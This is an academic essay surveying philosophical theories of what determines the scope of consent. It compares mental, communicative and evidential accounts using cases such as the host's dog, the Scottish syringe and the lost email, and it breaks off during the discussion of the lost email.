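# Whether the scope of consent depends on what the consenter understands and controls

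## What consent does and what its scope is

A person who consents permits others to do something they would otherwise owe it to her not to do. A patient consents to surgery, a householder to a visit, an owner to the loan of a car. Each consent permits some acts and leaves others forbidden, and the acts it permits are its scope. Philosophers have written a great deal about what consent is and much less about what determines its scope, the subject of Dougherty's book *The Scope of Consent* (2021).

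Suppose a host lets a friend stay in her summer house while she is away. They settle the dates and say nothing more. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, uses this case to separate the question of what consent is from the question of what determines its scope. The host has plainly consented to something, but the guest can't tell from that alone whether he may bring his partner or his dog.

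"Consent" here means giving permission. In everyday use the word also covers agreement, and a person can agree to something without giving permission. Someone who agrees to mow a neighbour's lawn has taken on a job, but he has not permitted the neighbour to mow his.

### Rights, duties and waiver

The host can give permission because she has a right to withhold it. Most philosophers describe such rights with a scheme that the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) devised. Its central element is the claim, which the entry *Rights* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines by a corresponding duty: A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. The duty can also be to refrain from doing something. The host has a claim that the guest stay out of her house, which is the same fact as the guest having a duty to her to stay out. She has the same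 kind of claim against everyone else.

In Hohfeld's terms, a person has a privilege to do something when he has no duty not to do it. A person has a power when she can change her own or someone else's claims, duties and privileges. To consent is to exercise a power. When the host says "do stay", she waives her claim against the guest, so his duty to keep out ends and he gains a privilege to be there.

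An owner who waives a claim keeps the right itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a computer's owner can waive her claim over it by letting someone use it, annul the claim by abandoning the computer, or transfer the claim by making the computer someone else's property. The host who lends her house only waives her claim. She still owns the house, and a passing hiker has the same duty to keep out as before.

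Neil Manson, a philosopher at Lancaster University, describes consent in the same way in *The Scope of Consent* (Manson, 2018), a handbook entry that shares its title with Dougherty's book. On his account, consent makes an exception to a right only for certain people and certain acts. *Permissive consent* (Manson, 2016) illustrates both limits with a vintage motorbike. If the owner lets one person take it and a different person rides off on it, the second person wrongs her. The permitted borrower would also wrong her if he took her prize cutlery.

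Chadha (2021) states this more exactly in *Conditional Consent*. A general right, such as a right over one's home, consists of many specific rights, each against a specific person's doing a specific thing. For example, the host has one right against the guest's sleeping in the house and another against the hiker's sleeping there. Consent waives some of these specific rights but not others, and its scope depends on which ones it waives. On this view, the guest's question about the dog is whether the host's "do stay" waived one particular right.

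### Four questions that run together

The parties to a dispute over the dog may disagree about whether the host consented, what her consent covered, whether it was valid, or whether the guest acted rightly in relying on it. It helps to know which of these questions they disagree about.

Whether the host gave consent depends on what counts as giving it, and philosophers disagree about that. Some hold that a decision in her mind is enough. Others hold that she must say or do something, and some of them add that the guest must understand what she says or does. Chadha calls giving consent "tokening" and treats it as the first of three requirements for morally valid consent to an act. The other two are that the consent be valid and that the act fall within its scope.

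Validity concerns whether the host was in a position to change the guest's duties at all. Millum and Bromwich, in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, say that a person who gives valid consent must be capable of autonomous decision-making, act voluntarily, and meet a condition of understanding. A host who hands over her keys at knifepoint does not act voluntarily, so she gives no permission, however clearly she speaks.

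An act can be wrong even when valid consent covers it. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, imagines someone who borrows a car, with the owner's consent, for an unimportant trip that leaves the owner's family stranded for days. The borrower does not violate the owner's right that he leave the car alone, but taking it may still be wrong. Consent also leaves other people's claims in place. In *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, Ichikawa (2022) describes a person who accepts a party invitation after promising a friend not to go. The host has permitted him to come, but she cannot release him from his promise to the friend. Ichikawa also distinguishes acting without consent from acting without checking for it. On his view, a guest who has the host's permission to bring a dog, but brings it without making sure of that permission, is careless with her rights but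 does not violate them.

Questions of scope and validity are the easiest to confuse, especially where one person has misled the other. Chadha notes that several readers mistook an argument about scope in Dougherty's earlier work on sex and deception for an argument about validity. The difference matters if, for example, the guest hides his plan to bring the dog. If the dog falls outside the scope of the host's consent, the guest may still sleep in the house and wrongs her only by bringing the dog. If his concealment makes her consent invalid, he wrongs her simply by being in the house.

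The line between giving consent and giving valid consent is also less clear than a list of questions suggests. Manson considers an owner who, under threat of death, signs a form saying that a man may take her motorbike. One could say that she only feigned consent, and that feigned consent is no more consent than a fake diamond is a diamond. One could also compare her signature to a forged theatre ticket, which is void but is still a ticket for a particular show. Manson leaves the choice open. On either view, her signature doesn't make it permissible for the man to take the motorbike, but the ticket comparison suggests that even void consent has a scope.

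### Content and scope

The content of an act of consent is what it represents as permitted. Manson gives it the general form that some person or persons may do some kind of act. A signature extracted by threat can have a definite content, such as that a particular man may take the motorbike, but its scope is empty because it doesn't make taking the motorbike permissible.

Content and scope can also differ without coercion. In a case from Chadha, Penelope owns a car and wrongly believes that she also owns a pen, which belongs to Rex. She tells Quintin that he may borrow the car and use the pen. The content of her consent includes both items, but its scope includes only the car, because she never had a right over the pen to waive. Chadha concludes that valid consent waives a right against an act if and only if the act is within the content of the consent and the consenter already had a right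 against that act. Under this rule, scope can be narrower than content but never wider.

Chadha's rule is useful, but it does not settle the case of the dog because it leaves open what determines the content of consent. If consent is a speech act, its content is the content of that act, but if it is a state of mind, its content may be whatever the consenter had in mind. When a host says one thing and thinks another, the content of the consent could be either, and the rule works equally well with both.

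Both content and scope concern kinds of act, so consent can cover particular acts that nobody has thought of. Manson asks what a woman permits when she lends a man her camera. The particular act that follows happens at one moment, along one path through the room, and perhaps while he is wearing a certain tie. If he had worn a different tie, he would have performed a different particular act, but her consent would still have covered it. She doesn't need to know what pictures he will take, and a man who has borrowed her car doesn't need to ask her permission for each turn.

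Manson calls this feature of consent "open-but-bounded", and he finds it in communication generally. A customer who asks for five red apples leaves it open which five she gets, but she has not asked for green apples or for five million. The loan of the camera likewise permits countless acts that the lender never pictures, but it does not permit the borrower to sell the camera. This is because, in Hohfeld's scheme, a sale transfers the owner's claim to a new owner, whereas a loan only waives it in the borrower's favour. Manson's own example of a forbidden sale comes from medical research. People who give tissue to a biobank may consent to research uses that nobody can yet describe, but this broad consent does not allow the biobank to sell their data or pass it to the police.

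It can be hard to say where the scope of consent ends, even when everyone agrees that it has limits. Manson describes a man who asks a woman for a kiss, hears an enthusiastic yes, and leaves the room. If he comes back after twenty years, her answer surely no longer covers the kiss. It is less clear whether it does if he has been for a forty-minute bicycle ride, or just round the block. Her consent had a time limit even though she mentioned none. People can set such limits in advance, as when a lender asks how long the borrower wants the camera, hears "a week" and replies that she needs it back in five days. But they usually do not, so something other than explicit words must help determine the scope of consent.

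### Awareness, control and publicity

Three things might determine the scope of consent. The first is the consenter's awareness, meaning what she knows, believes or has in mind about the act. The second is her control, meaning her ability to settle by her own choice which acts are permitted. The third is publicity, the requirement that something other people can observe or find out should settle whether she has consented and to what. In an easy case, all three are present. The host pictures the guest's dog, decides that it may come, and tells the guest so.

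When a host makes a mistake, the scope of her consent can differ from what she understands. In a variant that Woodard describes, the host says "Please, bring your dog!" while thinking of a golden retriever, but the guest's dog is a Labrador. She doesn't know about any Labrador. Her public words still cover the dog, and Woodard's intuition is that the guest may bring it, even if the host privately intended to keep Labradors out. It is harder to say whether the host controlled what she permitted. She chose her words freely and could have added "but no Labradors", yet she gave a permission she did not mean to give.

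Now suppose the host knows all about the Labrador, so her awareness is complete. She decides that the dog is welcome and emails the guest to say so, but the email lands in his spam folder. If her decision alone is enough for consent, her control is also complete, though the guest has no way of knowing what he may do. If consent requires the guest to receive and understand the message, her control depends on whether the spam filter lets it through. Renzo uses a similar case of a lost email to argue that such a requirement leaves the consenter "hostage to fortune".

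Publicity can also hold without awareness or control. Suppose a host has just moved to a district where everyone else takes the loan of a summer house to include the borrower's partner, and she has never heard of this custom. An observer could find out what people there understand by such an offer, but the host neither knew of that understanding nor chose it. The rival views of scope disagree about whether the custom binds her.

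No view of consent can require the consenter to know everything about an act. Manson gives the example of a patient who consents to a blood test without knowing that the syringe comes from Scotland. If consent covered only the features she knew about, it would permit nothing, because every act has endless features that nobody knows. On Manson's view, the patient needs to know only what bears on her rights. There is a rule against piercing her skin, but none against using Scottish objects as such. She must know that the act involves piercing her skin and intend to make an exception for it.

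He then supposes that the patient has a phobia of Scottish things. If she tells the clinician about it, she makes the syringe's origin matter when it did not before, and he may not use a Scottish one. If she could easily tell him but keeps quiet, theorists disagree about whether he wrongs her by using one. Those who locate consent in the mind must say that he does, though perhaps blamelessly. Those who treat consent as a public act say that he does not, because she never declared the restriction and so it is not part of her act. Her awareness is the same on both accounts, and the disagreement is over whether her control extends to limits that nobody else could detect.

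Ichikawa sees the same tension throughout Dougherty's book. People should control what they consent to, and it should not be too hard for others to know what that is, but a theory that satisfies one of these ideas tends to conflict with the other. Of the four views below, the first two hold that an act is within scope only if the consenter intends to permit it. The third, Dougherty's own, drops that condition. The fourth relies mainly on the shared practices that, as Manson observes, let people consent in very few words. Manson himself combines such background norms with the consenter's intentions.

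| View | What fixes the scope | What the view protects |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Which acts the consenter intends to permit | Her authority over her own rights |
| Communication | Which acts she intends to permit and the receiver understands her to permit | Her ability to direct what others do through her consent |
| Evidence | Which acts the evidence, including evidence the receiver ought to gather, sufficiently supports reading her as meaning to permit | The receiver's ability to justify his conduct to her |
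| Convention and context | Which acts her words or conduct permit, given shared practices and what the parties take for granted | People's ability to rely on one another without spelling everything out |

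## The view that the consenter's intention fixes the scope

The American legal theorists Heidi Hurd, Larry Alexander, Peter Westen and Kimberly Ferzan hold that consent is a state of mind. On this mental account, a host permits her guest to use the summer house as soon as she decides that he may, and by saying "do stay" she only informs him of it. Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, compares consent to magic because a person can turn a trespass into a dinner party, or a theft into a gift, by an act of will. If consent is a decision, its scope seems naturally to depend on what the consenter decided, whatever she said.

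### Consent as a state of mind

In *Consent, Culpability, and the Law of Rape*, Ferzan (2016) thinks people can give permission through a mental act with no outward sign, just as they can add two and two or choose a flavour of ice cream. If she sees her neighbour crossing her lawn to reach the street and thinks "that is okay with me", then in her view he does not wrong her, even if he never learns what she thought.

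Ferzan finds support for this view in American tort law. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, gives an example that bears on scope. A patient agrees to an operation on the septum of his nose. He also wants the surgeon to take out his tonsils but forgets to say so. While the patient is unconscious, the surgeon performs both operations. According to the Restatement, the surgeon is not liable, because the patient's actual willingness counts as consent to the tonsillectomy even though he never mentioned it.

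The example carries limited weight, because neither the Restatement's notes nor a later survey by the legal scholar Kenneth Simons identifies a real case of this kind. In *A New Framework for Understanding Consent in Tort Law*, Simons (2026) also argues that disputes about scope arise partly because people overlook differences between several legal categories of consent. A rule that fits one category may not fit consent in general.

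Renzo has a more direct argument for treating speech as mere evidence. Suppose everyone is connected to a device that lights up whenever they waive a claim. A man who wants to borrow a friend's car sees her light come on. It is hard to see why he should wait for her to speak, since she would only be telling him what he already knows. A light that showed only that she wanted him to take the car would not be enough, because she might want this and still decide against it. Those who think consent needs communication resist the argument, but it helps to identify the relevant mental state as a decision and not a wish.

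As Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) acknowledge in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, the theorists describe this state in different ways. Hurd holds that the consenter intends the act itself to take place. She models consent on *mens rea*, the guilty mind that criminal law requires of an offender. Under what she calls the first identity thesis, a consenter must intend the same things that an offender would have to be culpable about. If battery consists in knowingly touching someone without consent, for example, then a woman consents to a man's touch by intending that he touch her.

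One of Renzo's examples suggests this is too strong. An owner may let a friend use her car as a sign of friendship, without caring whether he ever drives it. She permits him to drive it, but she doesn't intend him to.

Westen (2004) requires less in *Some Common Confusions About Consent in Rape Cases*, where he describes consent as an attitude. On his account, a woman acquiesces in sex if she desires it unconditionally, prefers it in the circumstances she believes she is in, or is indifferent enough to leave the matter to others. He calls this "factual" consent because it does not by itself give the man a defence. A woman who submits at knifepoint may consent in this sense, since she would rather submit than be stabbed, but courts must still determine whether she chose freely.

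Alexander (2014), in *The Ontology of Consent*, says that to consent is to waive one's moral or legal objection to the act. He thinks acquiescence is too weak, because a person can acquiesce in something that she objects to but cannot stop. Ferzan sees the point but worries that ordinary people seldom think about claims and duties. They think "this is okay with me", and she calls this choice to allow the act "willed acquiescence". She treats the remaining difference from Alexander as a detail to work out later, but it matters for scope, because a person can be willing for something to happen without thinking that she is releasing anyone from a duty.

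### The autonomy argument

Defenders of the mental account appeal to autonomy to explain why a private decision can change what other people may do. Hurd understands autonomy as a capacity for self-legislation, which people exercise when they create or remove rights and duties by their own will. Woodard summarises the argument from autonomy as Dougherty presents it in *The Scope of Consent*. With a premise that Renzo supplies (the second below), it runs as follows:

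1. The power to consent is valuable because it gives people control over their moral boundaries, that is, over which acts by others would wrong them.
2. The power works in whatever way best serves the value that justifies people's having it.
3. A person controls her boundaries most easily if her decision alone can move them. If she also had to communicate it, she would face a further burden, and her message might not get through.
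4. Therefore, her decision alone is enough for consent.
5. Control over whether she consents is worth little to her without control over what she consents to.
6. Therefore, her intentions also settle which acts her consent covers.

The fifth step extends the argument from consent to its scope. Suppose a host could decide whether to lend her house but not whether the guest could bring his dog or hold parties there. She would have less reason to lend it, and her power to consent would be of little use to her.

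Renzo supports the third step with the case of a parent who sees on a security camera that an estranged son is about to take money from the parent's car. The parent cannot reach him but, not wanting him to become a thief, decides that he may have the money. In Renzo's view, the parent can then honestly tell the police that the son did not steal it. Renzo denies that the parent has merely forgiven a theft, as some people will say, because forgiveness comes after a wrong, whereas this decision prevents one. The son still shows disrespect by not asking, and Renzo calls the consent "defective" because the son takes no notice of the parent's will and may owe an apology. Renzo does not expect everyone to share his intuition, and he relies on the claim that people are better off with this power than without it.

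Autonomy gives weaker support to the claim that the power to consent is purely mental. Ferzan says autonomy also underlies the power to promise, yet she accepts that a silent vow creates no obligation to anyone else. She thinks consent is more like abandoning property, as when someone simply decides to leave her bicycle unclaimed. Renzo objects that if autonomy underlies both promising and abandonment, an appeal to autonomy can't show which of them consent resembles.

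He also points out that the receiver has an interest at stake, since a guest wants to know what he owes his host so that he can avoid wronging her. If the power to consent exists for his benefit as well as hers, the rule that gives her the most control need not be the best one. This problem is more serious for scope than for consent itself, because a guest can usually tell whether his host has said yes but can't know every reservation she has. Renzo still defends a mental view, but he limits what the consenter can do by thought alone. For example, she can't revoke her consent to something the receiver has already done.

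### The principle and the weaker condition

According to the Permissive Intention Principle, which is the conclusion of the autonomy argument, an act is within the scope of a person's consent if and only if she intends to release someone from the duty not to do it, provided that she has no conflicting intention. The proviso matters when a host intends to let her guest bring his dog but also to keep Labradors out, not realising that his dog is a Labrador.

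The Intention Condition is one half of this principle. Where X consents and Y receives the consent, an act A is within scope *only if* X intends to release Y from the duty not to do A. Under the full principle, this intention is also enough, so a host who intends to allow the dog has allowed it. Under the condition alone, she may also have to do something else, such as tell the guest. A theorist who thinks consent needs communication can therefore accept the condition and reject the principle. Because both theories include the condition, a counterexample to it is a problem for both.

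### Manson's Scottish syringe

Every act has features that the consenter doesn't know about, which is a problem for any theory that relies on her intentions. In Manson's example, a patient who doesn't know that the syringe was made in Scotland can't intend to permit a blood test with a syringe made in Scotland, but that is the test the clinician carries out.

Manson argues that what a person would have decided with more information is not a good general test of what she permitted. He imagines a woman who consents to casual sex with a man who, unknown to her, takes it as the beginning of a relationship and pesters her afterwards. She would have refused if she had known, but her consent still covered the sex. So the syringe's origin may matter even if the woman in the syringe case would have agreed anyway.

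Manson's own solution is that the patient's knowledge and intention need only concern the kind of act that would breach her rights. This draws on Hurd's comparison with the guilty mind. A clinician who took blood by force would be to blame for piercing someone's skin, but nobody would ask whether he had a guilty mind about using a Scottish object. Manson applies the same limit to the patient's intention, so her consent covers the otherwise forbidden acts that she has the power to permit and intends to permit, when done by the people she intends to permit.

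On this solution, the consenter's intentions still do much to determine the scope of her consent. In another of Manson's cases, a man enters a dark bedroom and a woman has sex with him, believing that he is her partner. He acts without her consent, because she intended to permit sex with her partner and not with him. Her mistake concerns who may touch her, and each person has his own duty not to touch her without consent. The patient, by contrast, is ignorant of a feature that no duty refers to.

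However, people can make new features matter. The patient with a phobia of Scottish things does this if she tells the clinician about it. If he doesn't know where his syringe was made, he must then find out before continuing. If she could easily tell him but keeps quiet, she still intends to exclude Scottish syringes, so under the Permissive Intention Principle the blood test falls outside the scope of her consent. The mental account therefore implies that the clinician wrongs her, even if he is blameless.

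Manson compares her to someone who promises to help clean a friend's car today while silently adding "but only if there is a total eclipse". On a mental theory of promising, the speaker has no duty to clean the car unless the eclipse happens. He offers this as an illustration, not a proof, and Alexander and colleagues can resist it because they agree that promises require communication and deny only that consent does.

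The autonomy argument helps them less with the silent patient. She already has control over the syringe, since she can exclude it with one sentence. Letting her exclude it by thought alone would add little to her control and would leave the clinician unable to know what he owes her. The case would be different if she were unable or afraid to speak, but Manson stipulates that she is neither.

### The mistake objection

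Dougherty rejects the Intention Condition, arguing that people with false beliefs can permit acts they do not intend to permit. Woodard's host invites the guest's dog while picturing a golden retriever, yet seems to permit the guest to bring his Labrador. Ichikawa recounts two of Dougherty's cases. In Telepathy, Deluded falsely believes that he can broadcast his thoughts. A stranger in a bar asks to try on his hat. To look generous in front of his date, Deluded says yes aloud, while trying to tell the stranger by telepathy that he may not take it. In Patriarchal Marriage, a wife believes that her wedding vows permanently waived her sexual rights against her husband. She wants to have sex and asks whether he would like to, adding that he does not need her permission. She can't intend to release him from a duty she thinks he no longer has, yet she seems to consent.

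A defender of the condition can reply that none of these people consented and that the receivers are merely blameless. Woodard calls this a natural reply and notes that Dougherty does not explicitly consider it. Hurd had already argued similarly in 1996. She discusses a woman who has sex with a man she mistakenly believes is the actor Robert Redford. On Hurd's view, the woman does not consent to sex with this man, but if she shows every sign of consenting, he may reasonably believe that she does and so lack a guilty mind.

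The reply depends on a distinction between wrongdoing and culpability, which Ferzan explains with two examples. A driver who runs someone over by accident may do wrong without being culpable. A man who shoots at a corpse, believing it to be a living person, is culpable although he kills nobody. A defender of the mental account can say that the consenter's state of mind determines whether the receiver wrongs her, and that the receiver's evidence helps determine whether he is to blame.

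Westen describes a case in which this view seems right. A violent boyfriend threatens to beat Susan unless she brings a passer-by into the house and performs oral sex on him. She hides her fear, and the passer-by has no idea that anyone is forcing her. Where the law defines consent as an attitude, the passer-by has acted without her consent, but he has a defence because he lacked a guilty mind. Where the law defines consent as an expression, he has committed no sexual offence. Westen thinks that lawmakers may reasonably choose either definition, depending on what they want the offence to punish. Morally, though, it is more plausible that the passer-by wronged Susan without being able to know it than that her pretence made the sex consensual.

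This shows that the reply is coherent, but not that scope follows intention. The boyfriend's threat would make Susan's consent invalid on any view, so we can explain the wrong without appealing to the scope of her consent. In Dougherty's cases, nobody is under threat, and the explanation has to come from scope.

Intuitions about those cases are also less decisive than they seem. Woodard finds many of the cases odd but can't always tell whether the oddity concerns consent, its scope, the people involved, or the artificiality of the examples. Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, concedes a similar point about the wider debate, in which philosophers have reported opposite intuitions about uncommunicated consent. Someone who feels that the guest "did nothing wrong" may be judging only that he isn't to blame.

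The reply nonetheless fails in Patriarchal Marriage, because it implies that the husband wrongs his wife by accepting her invitation, even though her words match her wishes. This is implausible even if he is blameless. The better response is to describe her mental state differently. On Ferzan's account, the wife consents because she is willing for the act to happen, whatever she believes about her rights. Hurd can say that she intends the act. Alexander has more difficulty, since the wife can hardly waive an objection that she thinks she gave up at her wedding. The mental account can survive this case, but only if its defenders abandon the exact form of the Intention Condition and stop requiring an intention to release someone from a duty.

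The basic Labrador case is less of a threat to the mental account, because Manson's treatment of the syringe also applies to the dog. The guest had a duty not to bring a dog into the house without permission, and no separate duty about golden retrievers. The host intends to let him bring his dog, so her mistaken picture of it is like the patient's ignorance of where the syringe was made. This reasoning does not help if she also privately intends to keep Labradors out. A defender of the mental account must then say that the guest wrongs her blamelessly.

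That is harder to accept than it sounds, because even a blameless wrong usually leaves something to put right. A driver who accidentally runs someone over at least owes an apology. Suppose the guest learns, after a week in the house, that his host secretly objected to Labradors. It would be strange if he owed her an apology for doing what she had asked him to do. If anything, she owes him an explanation. Saying only that he is blameless does not explain why an apology would be strange.

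Renzo's partial remedy is that a person who intentionally gives others reason to believe they have her permission forfeits the claim she would otherwise have against them. A host who lied about welcoming Labradors could not complain when one arrived. But Woodard's host makes an honest mistake about which dog she is inviting, so she forfeits nothing. The rule does not clearly apply to Deluded either, since he means to fool his date and sincerely believes he has told the stranger the truth.

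Deluded is about as far from ordinary life as any of the 52 short stories that Ichikawa counted in Dougherty's book, so little should depend on it. But unspoken reservations like the host's are common, so a defender of the mental account must accept either that guests, borrowers and clinicians often wrong people by doing exactly what those people told them they could do, or that a consenter's words can permit more than she intends.

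## The view that consent must be communicated

Private permissions, which only the consenter knows about, make it difficult to locate consent in the mind, as private reservations do. In Dougherty's case Joyride, which Ichikawa recounts, Anarchist is willing to let other people use their property but has never said so. Joyrider, unaware of this, breaks into Anarchist's car, drives it around and brings it back. Dougherty and Ichikawa both think that Joyrider acts without Anarchist's consent.

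The case supports what Woodard calls the Publicity Argument. People use rights to hold one another to account. An owner can complain that someone took her car, and a borrower can answer that she lent it to him. If she could waive her right by thought alone, their dispute would be settled by a fact that only she could observe. So consent must involve something that others can observe.

Defenders of the mental account can reply that Joyrider is culpable but does no wrong, like the man who shoots at a corpse. They can also point out that Anarchist is only willing in general and has made no decision about Joyrider, so on Alexander's version, Anarchist has not yet waived anything. Joyride therefore counts mainly against versions like Westen's, on which indifference can amount to consent.

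Manson's *Permissive consent* contains a harder case, because the woman in it has decided that a suitor may kiss her hand, and she wants him to. When he asks, she notices a wealthier suitor watching and says "No, you may not", intending to tell the first man the truth later. He kisses her hand anyway. Manson thinks that he is not only to blame but also wrongs her. That seems right, but a mental theorist can explain the wrong while still holding that she privately consented, since overriding an explicit refusal may be a wrong in itself.

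Manson also has a theoretical reason for his verdict. He thinks a consenter intends to change another person's reasons for acting by getting him to recognise that very intention, and she can't do this just by thinking. For the same reason, he rejects comparing consent to abandoning property. Someone who decides to abandon her bag at an airport gives up her right to it against everybody, whereas consent changes what particular people may do.

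### Control over conduct

Dougherty's Control Argument, as Woodard summarises it, gives another reason for requiring communication. A consenter wants what other people do to depend on her consent. Suppose a guest would have brought his dog whatever his host decided. Even if she had privately decided to allow it, her decision did not control what he did. It would have done so only if he had brought the dog because she consented, and he can't act for that reason unless he knows she consented.

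The autonomy argument for the mental account also appeals to control, but to control over which acts would wrong the consenter. The philosopher David Owens thinks that consent serves only this kind of control. Renzo disagrees because he thinks an owner's power to consent also guides a friend who wants her car, by directing him not to take it until he has her permission. This is true even if she hopes that he won't use the permission.

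The two kinds of control usually go together, since an owner who tells her friend "take the car" changes both his duty and his plans. If her message doesn't reach him, she can't change his plans. She can still change his duty on the mental account, but not under a strict communication requirement. The Control Argument shows why she should tell him her decision, but it needs a further premise to show that the decision has no moral effect until she does.

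### Attempt, observable behaviour and uptake

Dougherty (2018), in *On Wrongs and Crimes*, credits the legal philosopher Victor Tadros with separating three requirements that earlier writers had often run together:

- **Attempt.** The consenter must try to communicate, whether or not she succeeds.
- **Observable behaviour.** She must express herself publicly, in a way that gives the receiver sufficient evidence that she intends to release him from a duty.
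- **Uptake.** She must try to communicate, and the receiver must realise that she is giving consent.

The differences show up when communication goes wrong.

| Case | Attempt | Observable behaviour | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| An owner is willing to share her car but tells nobody | No consent | No consent | No consent |
| A woman tries to give permission by telepathy, which she believes she can do | Consent | No consent | No consent |
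| A woman says yes in a language that she wrongly thinks the man understands | Consent | No consent | No consent |
| A host emails her permission and the guest hasn't opened the email | Consent | Depends on whether unread evidence counts | No consent yet |

The telepathy case comes from Tadros, who accepts that the woman consents. Dougherty therefore classifies the attempt requirement as a sophisticated mental view, while Renzo treats it as a weak behavioural one. The Publicity Argument doesn't support the requirement under either classification, because an attempt need not leave any trace that others could observe.

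Tadros uses the foreign-language case to argue against the requirement of observable behaviour. Brenda tells Ahmed, in a language he doesn't understand, that she consents to sex, and they do not have sex. Tadros finds it "powerfully counterintuitive" to deny that she consented, and he thinks both of them have an interest in her having consented, not merely having tried to. Dougherty replies that a permission does not exist just because it would be valuable to have. Ahmed and Brenda can also value that she wanted to have sex with him and tried to tell him so. It is hard to see what more they would gain from a permission he never knew about.

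### The Successful Communication Principle

The counterpart of the uptake requirement for scope is the Successful Communication Principle. Under this principle, an act is within the scope of a person's consent when she intends to permit it by what she says or does, and the receiver correctly interprets her as intending to permit it. Millum and Bromwich hold a related view, that the giver and receiver of consent must share an understanding of how it will change the boundaries between them, which they reach through successful communication.

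Suppose a host writes "bring whoever you like", meaning the guest's partner and dog, but the guest thinks she means only people. Under the Successful Communication Principle, he may bring his partner but not the dog, whereas the Permissive Intention Principle allows him to bring both.

The communicative principle allows only acts that the consenter intends to permit, so it can narrow the scope set by her intentions but not widen it. It therefore protects the receiver less than its emphasis on publicity suggests. Although a guest who has permission will know that he has it, a guest can still believe wrongly that he has permission. If the host says "bring your dog" but silently excludes Labradors, the guest misinterprets her, and his Labrador falls outside the scope of her consent. Dougherty's mistake objection therefore applies here too.

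### Tadros's argument from practical reasoning

Tadros prefers the attempt requirement. His argument, which Dougherty and Renzo both set out, begins with what duties are for. A ship's captain may have a duty to hold a fair lottery to decide who escapes a sinking ship, even though she has reason to want her own child to live. Her duty rules out rigging the lottery, however much she would value the result. From this picture of duty, Tadros argues as follows:

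1. The primary function of a duty is to constrain the practical reasoning of the person who has it.
2. A person who consents releases someone from a duty, so she acts on an intention to change his practical reasoning.
3. She can't change his practical reasoning without communicating with him.
4. Nobody can intend to do what she believes is impossible.
5. Therefore, she consents only if she intends to communicate with him.

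Tadros adds that the attempt to communicate doesn't have to succeed. Once the consenter has tried to tell the receiver, he has reason to respond to a new fact, and his duty ends even if he fails to notice that fact. But someone who knows that she can't communicate can't consent.

Dougherty finds two ways to read the argument and thinks that neither establishes its conclusion. On the first reading, it is a claim about what must be going on in a consenter's mind. That claim is false, because people who think about duties differently can try to change duties without trying to change anyone's reasoning. Ferzan, for example, believes that a silent decision is enough for consent, so she could try to consent to a neighbour's crossing her lawn even if she had no way to contact him.

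The argument may instead be about what the receiver can know. If duties are meant to constrain his reasoning, he should be able to find out what they are. An attempt to communicate consent is then not enough, since he learns no more from an email that never arrives than from a silent thought. As Dougherty points out, this reading best supports requiring uptake, which Tadros rejects.

Renzo challenges the second step with the case of the estranged son on the security camera. The parent knows that no message can reach the son, so the decision to let him have the money can't be an attempt to influence his reasoning. Renzo still counts the decision as consent. He also argues that Tadros draws too much from the oddity of consenting to something while planning to keep the consent secret. Even if such a plan is incoherent, someone with no such plan might complete her consent in her mind and announce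 it afterwards.

Tadros can deny that the parent consents, but this fits awkwardly with his objection that requiring uptake would reduce people's control over the duties others owe them. The attempt requirement also reduces that control for anyone who, like the parent, has no way to send a message. If control matters most, the mental account is therefore better supported than Tadros's position, whereas prioritising the receiver's knowledge supports requiring observable behaviour or uptake.

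### Consent and shared understanding

A different argument that consent must be communicated starts from the relationship between the two people. Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, argues that control can't be the only thing that makes consent valuable. He describes a husband, Ted, who doesn't recognise that he needs the consent of his wife, Mary, to have sex with her. Mary can put up a protective barrier by an act of will, so Ted can touch her only when she lets him. Healey then supposes that she can also control whether his touching her would wrong her. Mary now controls both Ted's conduct and his duties, but something is still seriously wrong with their relationship.

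Healey thinks Ted goes wrong because he doesn't treat Mary's consent as a constraint when he decides what to do. He calls the usual account the Gate Opener Model, because it treats consent as a way of controlling who gets in. His own Relational Model adds that consent makes a valuable kind of relationship possible. In the central case, each person gives the other's consent its proper weight, each believes that they both do, and each believes that the other believes this.

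The model also applies to smaller matters. Dan treasures a book that his mother gave him, and his friend Carla wants to borrow it. Dan could keep the book safe by locking his door, and he could silently waive his right so that Carla would not wrong him by taking it, but it would still matter to their friendship that she asked.

Healey proposes a Publicity Condition, which requires that both people can observe an act of consent and know that they both can. He compares consent to a traffic light that one person operates and both can see clearly. The condition doesn't require them to reach a shared understanding, because that depends on what each believes about the other's mind. If consent also depended on those beliefs, it would again be hard to observe. Healey's condition therefore supports requiring observable behaviour, but not uptake.

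Someone could object that being disrespectful, as Ted is, differs from having sex without consent. Healey answers that Ted can stop being disrespectful only by recognising Mary's consent, so her interest in respect must bear on the rules of consent. This is a good reason to want a public practice of consent, but a weaker reason to deny that any private waiver ever works, because friends who nearly always ask can understand each other well enough. Healey himself warns against inferring the rules of consent directly from the interests behind it. He also limits his main claim to close relationships and thinks it may not apply to arm's-length economic dealings.

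*The Value of Uptake* (Räty 2024) defends a stronger requirement for some cases. Acts of consent can change personal relationships or make them possible, and Räty argues that at least some of these acts have no moral effect without uptake, acceptance or cooperation from the recipient. Both people must "cosign" them. This allows a mixed position in which the scope of only some consents depends on the recipient's response.

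*Consent, uptake, and wronging* (2025) defends an uptake condition by reinterpreting the duty that consent removes. It interprets Joyrider's duty as a duty to treat the owner's consent as a constraint on what he does, whereas it would normally be described as a duty not to take the car without that consent. On the article's interpretation, he violates the duty if he acts without recognising that the owner has consented, even if the owner has. Uptake is then part of what the receiver owes the consenter. Applied to scope, this means that a guest may bring the dog only if he recognises that his host's consent covers it.

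### The lost email

Renzo's example of the lost email shows that an uptake requirement would reduce the consenter's control. Dougherty assesses the loss using the philosopher Alan Wertheimer's distinction between negative autonomy, the ability to ensure that one is not consenting, and positive autonomy, the ability to ensure that one is. The requirement doesn't threaten negative autonomy, because on this view nobody consents without trying to. It limits positive autonomy, but Dougherty suspects that most people can get their message across with a little effort. A host who hears nothing back can send another email or telephone.

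Timing makes the problem harder. In a case from Tadros, Bill asks on Monday to borrow Sally's car on Wednesday. She emails her agreement on Tuesday, and he reads it on Thursday. The uptake requirement seems to imply that her consent came too late, but Tadros thinks she consented on Tuesday.

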